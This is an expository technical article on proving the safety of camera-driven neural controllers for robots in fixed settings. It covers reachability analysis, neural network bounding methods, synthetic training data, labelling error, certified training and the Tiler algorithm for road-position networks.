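# Verifying learned vision controllers for robots in fixed, known environments

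## Camera-driven controllers and what verifying one means

A vision controller is the part of a robot that turns camera images into actions, such as a steering angle or a braking force. Its core is a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that engineers fit to example images. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that lane-keeping assistants in ordinary cars already contain such networks. Researchers have also tried them on taxiing and landing aircraft. Engineers don't write the rule from pixels to actions by hand, so they can't check it by reading it line by line.

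Computer scientists use "verification" to mean a mathematical proof that a property holds for every case in a stated set. For a vision controller, the set might contain every position and heading a cart can have in one warehouse aisle, and the property might be that the cart never touches a shelf. Such a proof is far easier to attempt in a fixed, known environment. If the shelves, floor markings and camera mount stay where they are, a few numbers describing the cart account for most of what changes from one image to the next.

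### The closed loop

Take a cart that follows a painted line along that aisle. Its state is the short list of numbers that describe its situation at one moment: here the sideways distance from the line, the heading and perhaps the speed. The camera turns the state into an image, and the controller turns the image into an action. The dynamics (the physics of wheels, motors and floor) then turn the present state and the action into the next state, where the camera records a new image. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, because each action affects the images on which later actions depend. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write one turn of the loop as

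s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, P is the camera, C is the controller and f is the dynamics. From the inside of the formula outward, the camera records an image, the controller computes an action, and the robot moves.

Written this way, P gives exactly one image per state. A real camera at the same spot records different images in the morning and in the evening. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore give the camera model a second input for conditions such as lighting and weather, so that each state has a set of possible images. "Observation process" means the mapping from a state to the image or images that the camera could record in that state, so the term covers both versions.

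C can take two forms. In the first, a perception network estimates part of the state from the image (such as "0.3 metres right of the line"), and a conventional control law, often a single line of arithmetic, converts the estimate into a steering command. In the second, one end-to-end network maps pixels to the command, so there is no intermediate estimate to inspect.

What there is to prove depends on whether the network estimates a quantity, such as distance, or outputs a steering command. An engineer can check an estimated distance with a tape measure, so it makes sense to ask whether a perception network is accurate before considering the physics. A steering command rarely has a single right value, so the natural property for an end-to-end network concerns the whole loop, for example that the cart stays within a metre of the line. The designer of a perception network can also ask about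 the whole loop, but the network's accuracy doesn't settle that question, because an error of 20 centimetres is harmless in the middle of a wide aisle and may mean a collision next to a shelf. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, divide the field in the same way, into work on the learned component alone and work on the component together with the physics around it.

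### Testing, falsification and verification

Suppose a simulator runs the cart 3,000 times from randomly drawn starting states and the cart never hits a shelf. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so the engineers have decent grounds to think the rate is lower. Such testing is valuable, but it only gives evidence about the failure rate under the conditions the engineers sampled. The cart could hit the shelf every time it starts from a particular nearby position and heading, and the test would miss this if that starting state was never drawn.

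Falsification is a search for one case that violates the property. An optimiser might gradually shift the starting state and the lighting in whatever direction brings the cart closer to the shelf. One confirmed collision refutes the claim that the cart never collides, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim, however long the search runs. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups falsification with estimating failure probabilities as sampling methods, and treats analysing reachable states as a formal method.

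Researchers settle for sampling mostly because it can handle larger systems than proof can. A sampling method only has to run the system, so it can treat the controller as a black box, whereas a proof has to work through the inside of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes this as trading formal guarantees for scalability. According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers have falsified driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters. Tran and Xiang judged in 2020 that verification could not yet handle control systems with perception components at all, but Akinwande and colleagues now verify closed loops that include a learned model of the camera. They still run falsification first, since it takes the least computation of any stage in their procedure and plain uniform sampling finds most of the failures in their experiments.

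### A stable output is not yet a correct one

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which can be defined without describing a robot or the camera's surroundings. A network is locally robust at a labelled image if its answer stays the same whenever each pixel changes by no more than a small amount, such as one brightness level in 255. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls robustness the most-studied correctness property and gives its generality as one reason, since the same definition fits a classifier of cats, road signs or malware.

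Local robustness does not guarantee correctness. A network that outputs "on the line" for every image is perfectly robust, but it will drive the cart into a shelf. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) note that a person has labelled only the image at the centre of each region, so the right output for the other images is unspecified. They instead define correctness using the states of the world and an observation process. *Generate and Verify* (2020) adds that local robustness gives no information about the kinds of images on which a network will perform correctly in general.

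When the change is a camera movement, such a region covers very little of the world. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots in which the verifier must show that a network's label stays the same when the camera shifts or turns slightly. The images measure 32 by 56 pixels. The example shift is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot at walking pace covers in about seven microseconds. A proof for an entire aisle would need an enormous number of such regions and the correct label for each.

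### How a verifier bounds a network

Proofs about robots still use the same methods as robustness proofs. A verifier takes a set of inputs and a condition on the output. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adopts a definition in which the verifier either certifies that the condition holds for the whole set or returns a counterexample, an input that violates the condition.

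A network consists of many small units, or neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and passes the sum z through a simple bend. A common bend is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative sums by zero and leaves positive sums alone. Consider a toy end-to-end controller with two pixels, x1 and x2. While the cart stands somewhere in a certain small region to the right of the line, x1 lies in [0.2, 0.4] and x2 in [0.5, 0.6]. The network computes

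h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2),  h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2),  y = h1 − 0.5 h2

and a negative y steers left, back towards the line. Does the cart steer left for every pair of pixel values in those ranges? There are infinitely many pairs, so trials can't answer this.

Interval arithmetic can prove that y is negative for every x1 in [0.2, 0.4] and x2 in [0.5, 0.6]. The value of 2x1 − x2 is smallest when x1 is smallest and x2 is largest, which gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Its largest value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h1 lies in [0, 0.3]. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0.7, 1.0], and so does h2. Since y = h1 − 0.5h2, it is at least 0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = −0.5 and at most 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.05, so it is always negative.

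The true range of y is narrower, [−0.45, −0.15]. An output of −0.05 would require both h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.7, but these require x1 = 0.4 and x1 = 0.2 respectively, so they can't occur together. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each neuron but not their shared dependence on the same pixels. Its result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. A proof from an over-approximation is valid because whatever holds for the whole larger set also holds for the smaller set inside it. However, the method leaves some true properties unproved. For example, y never exceeds −0.1 in this network, but the interval bound of −0.05 can't establish that.

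Linear relaxation recovers much of the loss by tracking how each neuron depends on the pixels. *Fast and Complete* (2020) distinguishes three cases for a ReLU. If its input can't be negative, the ReLU passes it through unchanged; if its input can't be positive, the output is zero; and if the input range crosses zero, the ReLU is unstable. In the toy network, h2 is the first kind and equals x1 + x2 exactly. Only h1 is unstable, with an input z between −0.2 and 0.3. The verifier bounds h1 between two straight lines. The upper line joins the end points of the graph, so h1 ≤ 0.6z + 0.12. The lower line is h1 ≥ αz, where the verifier may choose any slope α from 0 to 1 (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026).

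Substituting the upper line gives y ≤ 0.7x1 − 1.1x2 + 0.12, which is largest at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.5 and equals −0.15 there. For the lower end the choice of slope matters a lot:

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.25 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
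| True range | −0.45 | −0.15 |

A poor slope gives a looser bound than plain intervals, and the best slope happens to give the exact bound. In a network with many layers, even the best slopes don't give an exact bound, because each unstable ReLU adds some slack and later layers can amplify it.

When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. In the toy network, it would split on h1. If 2x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = 2x1 − x2 and y = 1.5x1 − 1.5x2. If 2x1 ≤ x2, then h1 = 0 and y = −0.5(x1 + x2). Within each case y is linear, so the bounds are exact: [−0.45, −0.15] in the first and [−0.45, −0.35] in the second. The verifier has to include each case's condition when it computes these bounds. Without the condition 2x1 ≥ x2, the first formula could fall to −0.6. In a larger network, the verifier bounds each case and drops those in which the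 property already holds. It stops if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise splits the remaining cases again.

Every split doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 unstable ReLUs has up to 2^300 cases. The problem is NP-complete in general (no known method avoids exponential growth on the worst instances), but instances in practice tend to be easier. Ladner and colleagues include a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each. The original proofs on these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished; the 2026 contest allows 116 seconds per property. α,β-CROWN won that contest by combining branch and bound with linear bounds whose slopes are tuned much as described above.

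A verifier could also split the inputs rather than the neurons. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) dismisses this as inefficient when there are many inputs. Halving each pixel's range just once in a 32 by 32 image produces 2^1024 boxes, far too many to check. A cart's state has only two or three numbers, so if the verifier can express the image in terms of the state, it can split the state instead. This is a major reason why the proofs start from states rather than pixels.

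A computer-generated proof also depends on the correctness of the program that produced it. The contest gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer, and two of its benchmarks are designed to catch faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, while networks run on rounded numbers, so a property proved with a very small margin may fail when the network runs.

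### From one bound to a reachable set

So far the verifier has bounded only one of the network's actions. To prove anything about the cart's motion, it must propagate that bound through the dynamics, then repeat the whole process for the next time step.

The verifier first divides the possible starting states into a grid of small cells and takes one cell at a time. Suppose the toy cart's only state is its distance s to the right of the line, the cell is s in [0.4, 0.6] metres, and the two pixel ranges above enclose every image from that cell. Let the dynamics be s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.5y. With y in [−0.5, −0.05], the cart's next position lies between 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and 0.6 − 0.025 = 0.575. This interval is an over-approximation of the reachable set after one step, which is the set of all states the cart can be in at that moment. For the second step, the verifier bounds the images from [0.15,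 0.575], then the actions, then the positions, and it repeats this process up to a chosen number of steps.

The cell was 0.2 metres wide, but the set after one step is 0.425 metres wide. A wider set of positions produces a wider set of images, which loosens the action bounds and widens the next set further. Some of the growth comes from treating s and y as unrelated, which allows for the cart furthest from the line receiving the weakest correction. Akinwande and colleagues address this with symbolic analysis, which treats several steps of the loop as one formula and so preserves the connection between position and action. It takes a lot of computation, so they use it only for cells that less demanding methods cannot resolve.

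Each cell finally receives one of three verdicts. It is safe if the computed sets avoid every shelf at every step and, where the task requires it, end in a goal region. It is unsafe if the cart demonstrably fails from it, and unresolved otherwise. Papers define "unsafe" differently. Geng and colleagues call a cell violating only when they can prove from their bounds that every start in it fails, whereas Akinwande and colleagues mark the whole cell once sampling finds one confirmed failure, even though other starts in it may succeed. The second convention makes the unsafe region look larger, but it never puts a bad state into the safe region.

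There are two kinds of unresolved cells. A mixed cell contains both good and bad starting states, so even the tightest bounds can't settle it as a whole. Geng and colleagues split these cells along the border between the good and bad states. A loose cell is entirely good or entirely bad, but the computed sets are too wide to show it. They split these along the state dimension that most changes the controller's actions. On CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole and the state has four numbers, this approach left 8.18% of the starting region unresolved within a fixed computing budget, compared with 21.88% when they halved every dimension. An unresolved cell lacks a proof, which is not evidence that it is dangerous.

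A proof that a controller is safe for 50 steps also doesn't cover step 51, unless every state the robot could be in at step 50 lies inside a region already proved safe for 50 steps. In that case, the same argument applies again from there.

### Which images are possible?

The toy calculation took the pixel ranges as given. Suppose instead that the observation process is known exactly, with x1 = s − 0.2 and x2 = 0.3 + 0.5s. As s runs from 0.4 to 0.6, these formulas produce the same ranges as above, but the two pixels brighten together, so the pair x1 = 0.4, x2 = 0.5 never occurs. On the pairs that do occur, y stays within [−0.4, −0.3] and the next position within [0.225, 0.45]. A perfect verifier given only the two pixel ranges would still report y in [−0.45, −0.15], since that is the network's exact output range on the full box. Better bounds on the network can't close this gap, because it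 comes from images that the camera would never record.

Nobody has the two formulas for a real camera. Even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels allows 256^1024 arrays, nearly all of which look like random noise. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from the camera image. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left", but found it practically impossible to write "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixels. When they allowed every pixel value instead, the verifier always produced counterexamples, such as images without any texture, that experts rejected because a camera on a road would not record them.

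They worked around this by training a second network to recognise a right-hand bend from the first network's late layers. They also assumed that neuron values on the road stay within limits observed in the training data, with a monitor in the car to raise a warning when they don't. Under those assumptions, they proved the statement about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight in a right-hand bend, and they suspected that the network itself was at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lane, the recogniser did about as well as random guessing.

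Any proof about a camera-driven robot needs a model of which images the camera could record, either derived from geometry or learned by training an image generator. If the model allows too many images, the verifier leaves some cells of the state space unresolved that a more accurate model would settle. Allowing too few is worse, because the verifier can return "safe" even though the real camera may record an image that the proof didn't cover. No equation specifies which pixel arrays are possible images of an aisle, a runway or a road, so there is no exact reference for checking the model.

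## Training an object locator on synthetic and labelled images

Perception networks are also laborious to train because there is no equation for camera images. Training takes thousands of images, each paired with the state in which the camera recorded it. A renderer (a program that draws pictures of a 3D scene) can produce any number of these pairs because it computes each image from a known state. But a network trained on rendered images may fail on photographs. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) reported in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* what they believed to be the first deep network to guide a real robot after training only on simulated colour images.

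### Locating a block on a table

The robot had to pick up a block from a table. The network's task was to output the coordinates of the block's centre from one webcam image. The researchers trained detectors for each of eight shapes, including a cone, a cube and a tetrahedron. Since they had one uncalibrated camera, they fixed the height of the table in the simulator, which left only the block's two coordinates on the tabletop unknown.

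For every image, the simulator randomly chose new positions for the block and up to ten other objects, new lights, and new textures for every surface, including the floor and the robot. Each texture was a flat random colour, a gradient or a chequered pattern. The images were not meant to look realistic. The simulator also moved the simulated camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around the real camera's approximate position and turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). The block's size and shape stayed the same but its colour changed, so the locator could not use colour to find it.

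This technique is domain randomisation. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes an image as o(x, e), where x is what matters for the task, such as the block's position, and e is what doesn't, such as textures and lighting. Training searches for the network N with the smallest average loss

E[ loss(N(o(x, e)), y) ]

Here y is the label, the right answer for the image, and E is the average over random draws of x and e. The function o is an observation process that takes the conditions as a second input. Because y doesn't change with e, a network whose output depends on the textures has a higher average loss than one that uses shape alone. The researchers hoped that a real table under real lamps would then work like one more draw of e. The formula doesn't ensure this, so they had to test it on photographs.

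The object locator is a modified VGG-16, a standard image network, that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. At each training step, a program runs a small batch of images through the network and computes the loss, which is based on the distance between the estimated and true positions. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With the usual step size, training could get stuck with the network placing every block at the centre of the table. A step size about ten times smaller helped to avoid this.

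Tobin and colleagues tested the detectors on 480 webcam photographs, 60 for each of the eight shapes, none of which were used in training. They measured the true positions by aligning each block with a grid on the tabletop. The average error across the shapes was 1.0 cm for a block alone, 1.2 cm with other objects around it and 1.6 cm when one of them partly hid it. On rendered images the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm. They reported the best network from a small search over training settings, so the errors may be slightly understated. The detectors were still accurate enough for a robot using two of them to pick up the right block in 38 of 40 attempts.

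They also removed parts of the method one at a time, training each version on 20,000 images. The errors on real photographs, in centimetres, were:

| Training | Block alone | Other objects present | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| No camera randomisation | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects in training | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

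A network trained without clutter did nearly as well as the full method when the table was empty, but failed badly when it was cluttered. With 10,000 training images, the error rose sharply when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lighting. Adding more images helped up to about 50,000. With enough rendered images, a network that started from random weights did almost as well as one first trained on ordinary photographs, a step the researchers had expected to be necessary.

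### Where the labels come from

A renderer's labels are exact for the scene it draws, so they are wrong for the real scene only where the two scenes differ. If the real table is 1 cm higher than the modelled one and the camera looks down at 45 degrees, a block at a given spot in the image is about 1 cm horizontally from where the modelled scene would put it. A network can locate blocks perfectly in the rendered images and still be off by about 1 cm on the real table.

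Photographs need a separate measurement of the object's position. One option is a fiducial marker, a printed pattern whose position software can compute from an image. If the marker is visible in the training images, the network may learn to find it instead of the object. *Latent-Class Hough Forests for 6 DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2016) describes markers placed beneath household objects. This was impossible for objects piled in a bin, so the researchers labelled those by hand.

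Motion capture uses several cameras around a room to track reflective balls attached to the robot. It can locate the balls to within a millimetre, but somebody still has to measure the offset from them to the robot's own camera or to the object's centre. A difference between the motion capture clock and the robot camera's clock also causes errors. At 1 metre per second, a 10-millisecond difference puts the label off by 1 cm.

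*Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers of a 2025 bin-picking contest used a robot arm to score estimates of a part's pose (its position and orientation). The arm holds the part rigidly and moves it through many poses, while the arm's joint angles give the position of the gripper. Combining each pose estimate with the arm's reading gives an estimate of how the part sits in the gripper, and the average of these becomes the reference. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't reveal an error that is the same every time. If a network placed every part 3 mm too far along the part's own axis, the reference would shift by the same 3 mm and the network would get a perfect score. The method also depends on knowing how the camera sits relative to the arm. An error of half a degree there moves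 a point one metre away by almost 9 mm.

People can draw boxes around objects fairly quickly, but *SynPick* (2021) describes labelling poses by hand as slow and prone to error. Labelling conventions can also affect safety. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025) trained networks to find warehouse pallets and left out the label for any pallet less than 25% visible. That is reasonable for training a detector, but it means a network that ignores a mostly hidden pallet is correct according to its labels, even though a forklift can still hit that pallet.

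Label errors carry over into any later claim about the network. If the test labels are accurate to within 3 mm and the measured error is 15 mm, the true error could be as large as 18 mm.

### Learning actions instead of positions

Training an end-to-end network requires a target action for each image, such as the right steering angle, which a renderer can't supply. In imitation learning, an expert supplies these targets. The expert can be a person or, in a simulator, a conventional control law with access to the exact state, while the network gets only the image. Training then works as it did for the blocks, with a loss that compares the network's action with the expert's.

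The examples cover only the states that the expert visited. A small steering error takes the robot outside those states, where the network may make a larger error. A common remedy is to let the network drive, record what the expert would have done in each state it reaches, and retrain with these examples added.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The designer writes a reward, such as a point for each metre driven and a large penalty for touching a shelf. The training program tries actions and adjusts the network to make those that led to more reward more likely. Tobin and colleagues point out that this can take hundreds of thousands or millions of trials and that random exploration can be dangerous on a physical robot, so most training happens in simulators. Domain randomisation applies directly to reinforcement learning, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent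 for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes its use for a driving agent. Before the work on blocks, Sadeghi and Levine used randomised scenes to train a network that steered a real quadrotor through hallways. They started with a network trained on photographs, and avoiding walls requires less precision than grasping a block.

End-to-end training complicates a proof. The reward depends on simulated physics as well as simulated images, so a controller can exploit an error in either. And because training maximises the average reward, rare collisions may lower it too little to affect the learned controller.

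### Synthetic, real and mixed training on industrial parts

Factory parts are harder to locate than matt blocks. *Dataset of Industrial Metal Objects* (2022) notes that most of them are symmetric and lack texture, and that many are shiny, so their appearance depends on their surroundings. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) tested networks on 508 photographs of 32 such parts, including screws, washers and pneumatic fittings, some of which differ mainly in size.

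They measured mean average precision (mAP). A detector outputs boxes with part names, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. mAP@50 requires 50% overlap and combines missed parts and false alarms into one score out of 100, while mAP@50:95 averages over thresholds from 50% to 95%. The 50% threshold is lenient, since a box of the right size still passes when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, which is 1 cm for a part 3 cm wide.

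| Training images | mAP@50 | mAP@50:95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 synthetic | 95.1 | 82.9 |
| 4,000 synthetic and 1 real | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| 4,000 synthetic and 5 real | 98.5 | 89.3 |
| 4,000 synthetic and 10 real | 98.8 | 89.7 |

Adding a handful of photographs helped far more than adding rendered images, since the last enlargement of the synthetic set had raised mAP@50 by only 0.2 points. One photograph in this collection can show up to 64 labelled parts, so even a handful can provide many labelled examples.

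Bay and colleagues compared detectors trained on real images only, synthetic images only, both together, and synthetic images followed by real ones. They had 160 training photographs of pallets and 500 rendered images in each of three styles, from realistic warehouses to scenes with animal-fur textures and stray wheelchairs. They concluded that a balanced combination of real and synthetic images can give robust detectors, but each of their two test sets held only 20 photographs, so the results are weak evidence for ranking the four methods. *DOPER* (2026) describes a way of mixing the two kinds of image for pose estimation that reduces the labelling needed, because only the synthetic images need detailed labels and the real ones need just boxes and outlines.

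Results from the bin-picking contest are much less favourable to synthetic training. Huang and colleagues trained one pose network on synthetic images of the contest's own parts, and it scored 0.309 out of 1. A general model that they had not trained on these parts scored 0.581. The contest counted a pose as correct only if no point on the part's surface was off by more than a threshold, which ranged from 2 to 20 mm. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the training data caused the gap. In a cleaner test, the team trained another general model further on the synthetic part images, and its score on a similar millimetre measure fell from 0.614 to 0.587. They blame the drop on the difference between the synthetic images and real factory scenes.

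This is consistent with the good results on screws and washers, since finding a bounding box is much easier than estimating a pose to within a few millimetres. It also doesn't rule out training on rendered images. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025), a report on the main public contest in the field, describes a training set for general models with over two million synthetic images of more than 50,000 objects. A lack of such breadth may explain the weaker results from the part-specific images.

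On BOP's ranking for known industrial parts, an entry from October 2025 scored 0.841 by combining several camera views. It took an average of 375 seconds per image, which is too slow for a robot that has to react within a control cycle. An entry from September 2025 used a single colour-and-depth view and scored 0.702, taking 0.9 seconds.

### What a fixed site permits

Tobin and colleagues randomised almost everything because they assumed very little about the room. An engineer who knows the site can measure it instead. For example, *Increasing the Task Flexibility of Heavy-Duty Manipulators Using Visual 6D Pose Estimation* (2025) used about 50,000 rendered images of two objects for a large robot arm, all showing the objects upright, roughly facing the camera and at distances that occur in the application. During operation, the researchers used the same limits to reject implausible estimates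 before these reached the control system.

Araya-Martinez and colleagues tested whether scans of the real site and parts improve synthetic training images. They used Gaussian splatting, which turns a set of photographs into a 3D model made of many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Replacing random backgrounds with a scan of the real test environment left mAP@50 practically unchanged, at 92.1 instead of 92.5. Scanning the parts themselves did harm if they kept the scanned surfaces. Detectors trained on those parts reached 86.6, compared with 92.8 when the same scanned shapes had random materials. A likely reason is that a scan records the shadows and highlights at the time of scanning as part of the surface colour.

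Other kinds of site knowledge did help. The largest gain came from dropping the parts under simulated gravity, so that they lay as real parts do. Using the real camera's calibrated intrinsics (its focal length and the centre of its image) also helped. In the SynthRender images, though, the camera always points towards a chosen spot in the scene, so the training doesn't cover a camera whose bracket has been knocked askew. The results favour keeping constant whatever doesn't change at the site, such as the shapes, the lens and the range of poses, while still randomising light and surfaces. A scan of the background adds little to accuracy, but it can supply the model of possible images for a proof.

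A known site also makes it practical to retrain after a change. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht, 2026) studies car-body parts whose appearance varies between model years and plants. The researchers limited themselves to 200 synthetic training images and a small set of unlabelled photographs from the site. With plain random rendering, the detector reached an mAP@50:95 of 69.7. They then used an image generator to create new backgrounds for half the images, guided by descriptions of the site photographs, and the score rose to 73.9. Backgrounds from unrelated descriptions gave 73.1, so most of the gain needed no information about the site. Each score comes from a single training run, and the researchers don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

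A factory can retrain the network with modest time and hardware. Bay and colleagues rendered 500 images in about two hours on one consumer graphics card, and each training run took about 19 hours on a data-centre processor. But retraining changes the network's parameters, so any proof about the old network does not cover the new one, and the engineers have to run the verifier again.

### Why high accuracy on held-out images is no guarantee

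Training minimises average error, and a test on held-out images estimates it. But a safety proof needs a bound on the largest error, which can be much larger than the average. For the partly hidden tetrahedron, Tobin and colleagues report an error of 3.2 ± 5.8 cm over 20 photographs. If the second number is a standard deviation, as is usual, at least one estimate must have been off by about 9 cm or more. Errors can't be negative, so this much spread around such a small average requires one or more very large errors.

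A held-out set also covers only the conditions it was recorded in. The webcam stayed in one place for all 480 photographs, so they can't show how accurate the network would be if someone bumped the tripod. Held-out synthetic images are even weaker evidence. In the SynthRender experiments, Araya-Martinez and colleagues compared detectors trained with random materials and with hand-made ones. Both scored 99.3 on held-out rendered images, so that test alone couldn't show which was better. On photographs, they scored 95.1 and 92.5 respectively.

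Even an accurate score on real images may not predict how well a system will work on a robot. In the second phase of the bin-picking contest, one of Huang and colleagues' systems scored 0.54 and another 0.31. When the organisers ran both on a physical robot, the system that had scored 0.31 came first and the other came third. Huang and colleagues explain that the winning system found more of the parts, and that grasping didn't require millimetre accuracy.

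### Training a network that a verifier can handle

The network for the blocks would be hard to verify because its convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, apply a ReLU about 13.5 million times per image, compared with 300 times in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Reducing the input to 32 by 32 pixels would cut the number of ReLUs by a factor of 49, to roughly 276,000, but the image would lose detail. If it spans a metre of table, one pixel would cover about 3 cm instead of 4.5 mm. Using fewer and narrower layers would reduce the number further, and this is easier at a fixed site because the images vary less. ReLUs are convenient for verification because branch and bound can treat them exactly.

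Size isn't everything, because two networks of the same size can give very different bounds. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness p. A neuron with weights 0.5 and 0.5 computes p, and so does a neuron with weights 3 and −2. On every real image they agree, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer either. Interval arithmetic treats the pixels as independent. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in terms of the centre μ and radius r of each interval. A layer with weights W and offsets b produces

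μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the weights without their signs. If each pixel can vary by r, the first neuron's output has a radius of 0.5r + 0.5r = r, and the second neuron's has 3r + 2r = 5r. Over many layers such factors multiply, until the bounds are useless even though the network is accurate.

Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. At each step, the program computes the network's output on the training image and an interval containing its outputs for a whole box of inputs around that image. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the worst error that the interval allows. In the example, this favours the weights 0.5 and 0.5. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that researchers usually train with plain interval bounds, which are loose but easier to optimise, and keep tighter methods for the final proof. Recent schemes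 also mix in adversarial training, which uses the worst inputs that a search can find inside the box. Training for the worst case usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give it.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) applies certified training to neural controllers. Training on individual points often removed the visible violations, but left the bounds so loose that the verifier had to split the input region many times afterwards. The researchers therefore also split the region during training, so that the network only needs tight bounds on small pieces. For a camera-driven robot, the natural piece is a cell of the state space. The box around a training image would then have to contain every image the camera could record from that cell, and a box that lets each pixel's brightness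 vary by a fixed amount doesn't do this.

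## Checking a road-position network on every image its camera can take

Yang and Rinard introduced the Tiler algorithm in 2019 and revised it in 2022. For each cell, Tiler computes a box that contains every image the camera could record from that cell. It uses these boxes to bound a perception network's error over a whole scene. The main study uses a simplified road scene, in which the network estimates the camera's sideways position and its angle to the road from a single image.

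Shortly before, *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) had extended local robustness from pixel changes to transformations of the whole image, but each proof still covered only variations of a single image.

### What counts as a correct answer

A specification consists of a precondition, which states which inputs a program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what it must output for them. In the MIT lecture *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, Yang and Rinard use the square root as an example. The precondition is that the input x is at least 0. The postcondition is that the output is not negative and its square lies between (1 − ε)x and (1 + ε)x. With ε = 0.01, a program may return 2.005 as the root of 4, because 2.005² is about 4.02, which lies between 3.96 and 4.04.

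Neither half has a known formula in terms of pixels, and with a formula for the camera's position there would be no need for a network. Yang and Rinard therefore describe the world behind the images. The state space S contains every state in which the network has to work. The observation process g gives the set g(s) of images that the camera could record in state s, and the ground-truth function λ gives the right answer λ(s). Together, S and g define the feasible images:

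X̃ = { x : x ∈ g(s) for some s ∈ S }

A network N is correct to within a tolerance Δ if

|N(x) − λ(s)| ≤ Δ for every s in S and every x in g(s)

The function λ is usually trivial. In the road study, the state s consists of the camera's offset and angle, which are also what the network has to estimate, so λ(s) = s.

Two different states can produce the same image, in which case the network's estimate must be within Δ of both correct answers. Suppose S also included the distance travelled along the road, and the network had to estimate it. On a perfectly uniform road every distance gives the same image, so we can tell from the definition, before training a network, that none could guarantee an error below half the road's length.

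### From a piece of road to an error bound

The road is flat and straight, with a centreline and a side line 50 units away on each side. Yang and Rinard suggest reading one unit as roughly 5 cm, which makes each lane 2.5 m wide and puts the camera 1 m above the ground. The only things that vary are the camera's offset from the centreline, δ, which ranges from −40 to 40 units, and its angle, θ, which ranges from −60 to 60 degrees.

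The image is greyscale and measures 32 by 32 pixels. For each pixel, a program traces a ray from the camera through the pixel's centre and takes the brightness of whatever the ray hits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sky has brightness 0, the road 0.3, the centreline 0.7 and the side lines 1. The brightness changes gradually over 2 units at the edge of each line. If a ray goes p units to the right and q units down for each unit forward, it meets the road at a sideways position of

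X = δ + (20/q)(p cos θ − sin θ)

where 20 is the camera's height and X = 0 is the middle of the centreline. Since the brightness of the road depends only on X, every pixel is an explicit function of δ and θ.

Tiler then works in five steps:

1. Divide S into cells (Yang and Rinard call them tiles).
2. For each cell i, bound the right answer by an interval [l_i, u_i]. For the offset, these are simply the cell's edges.
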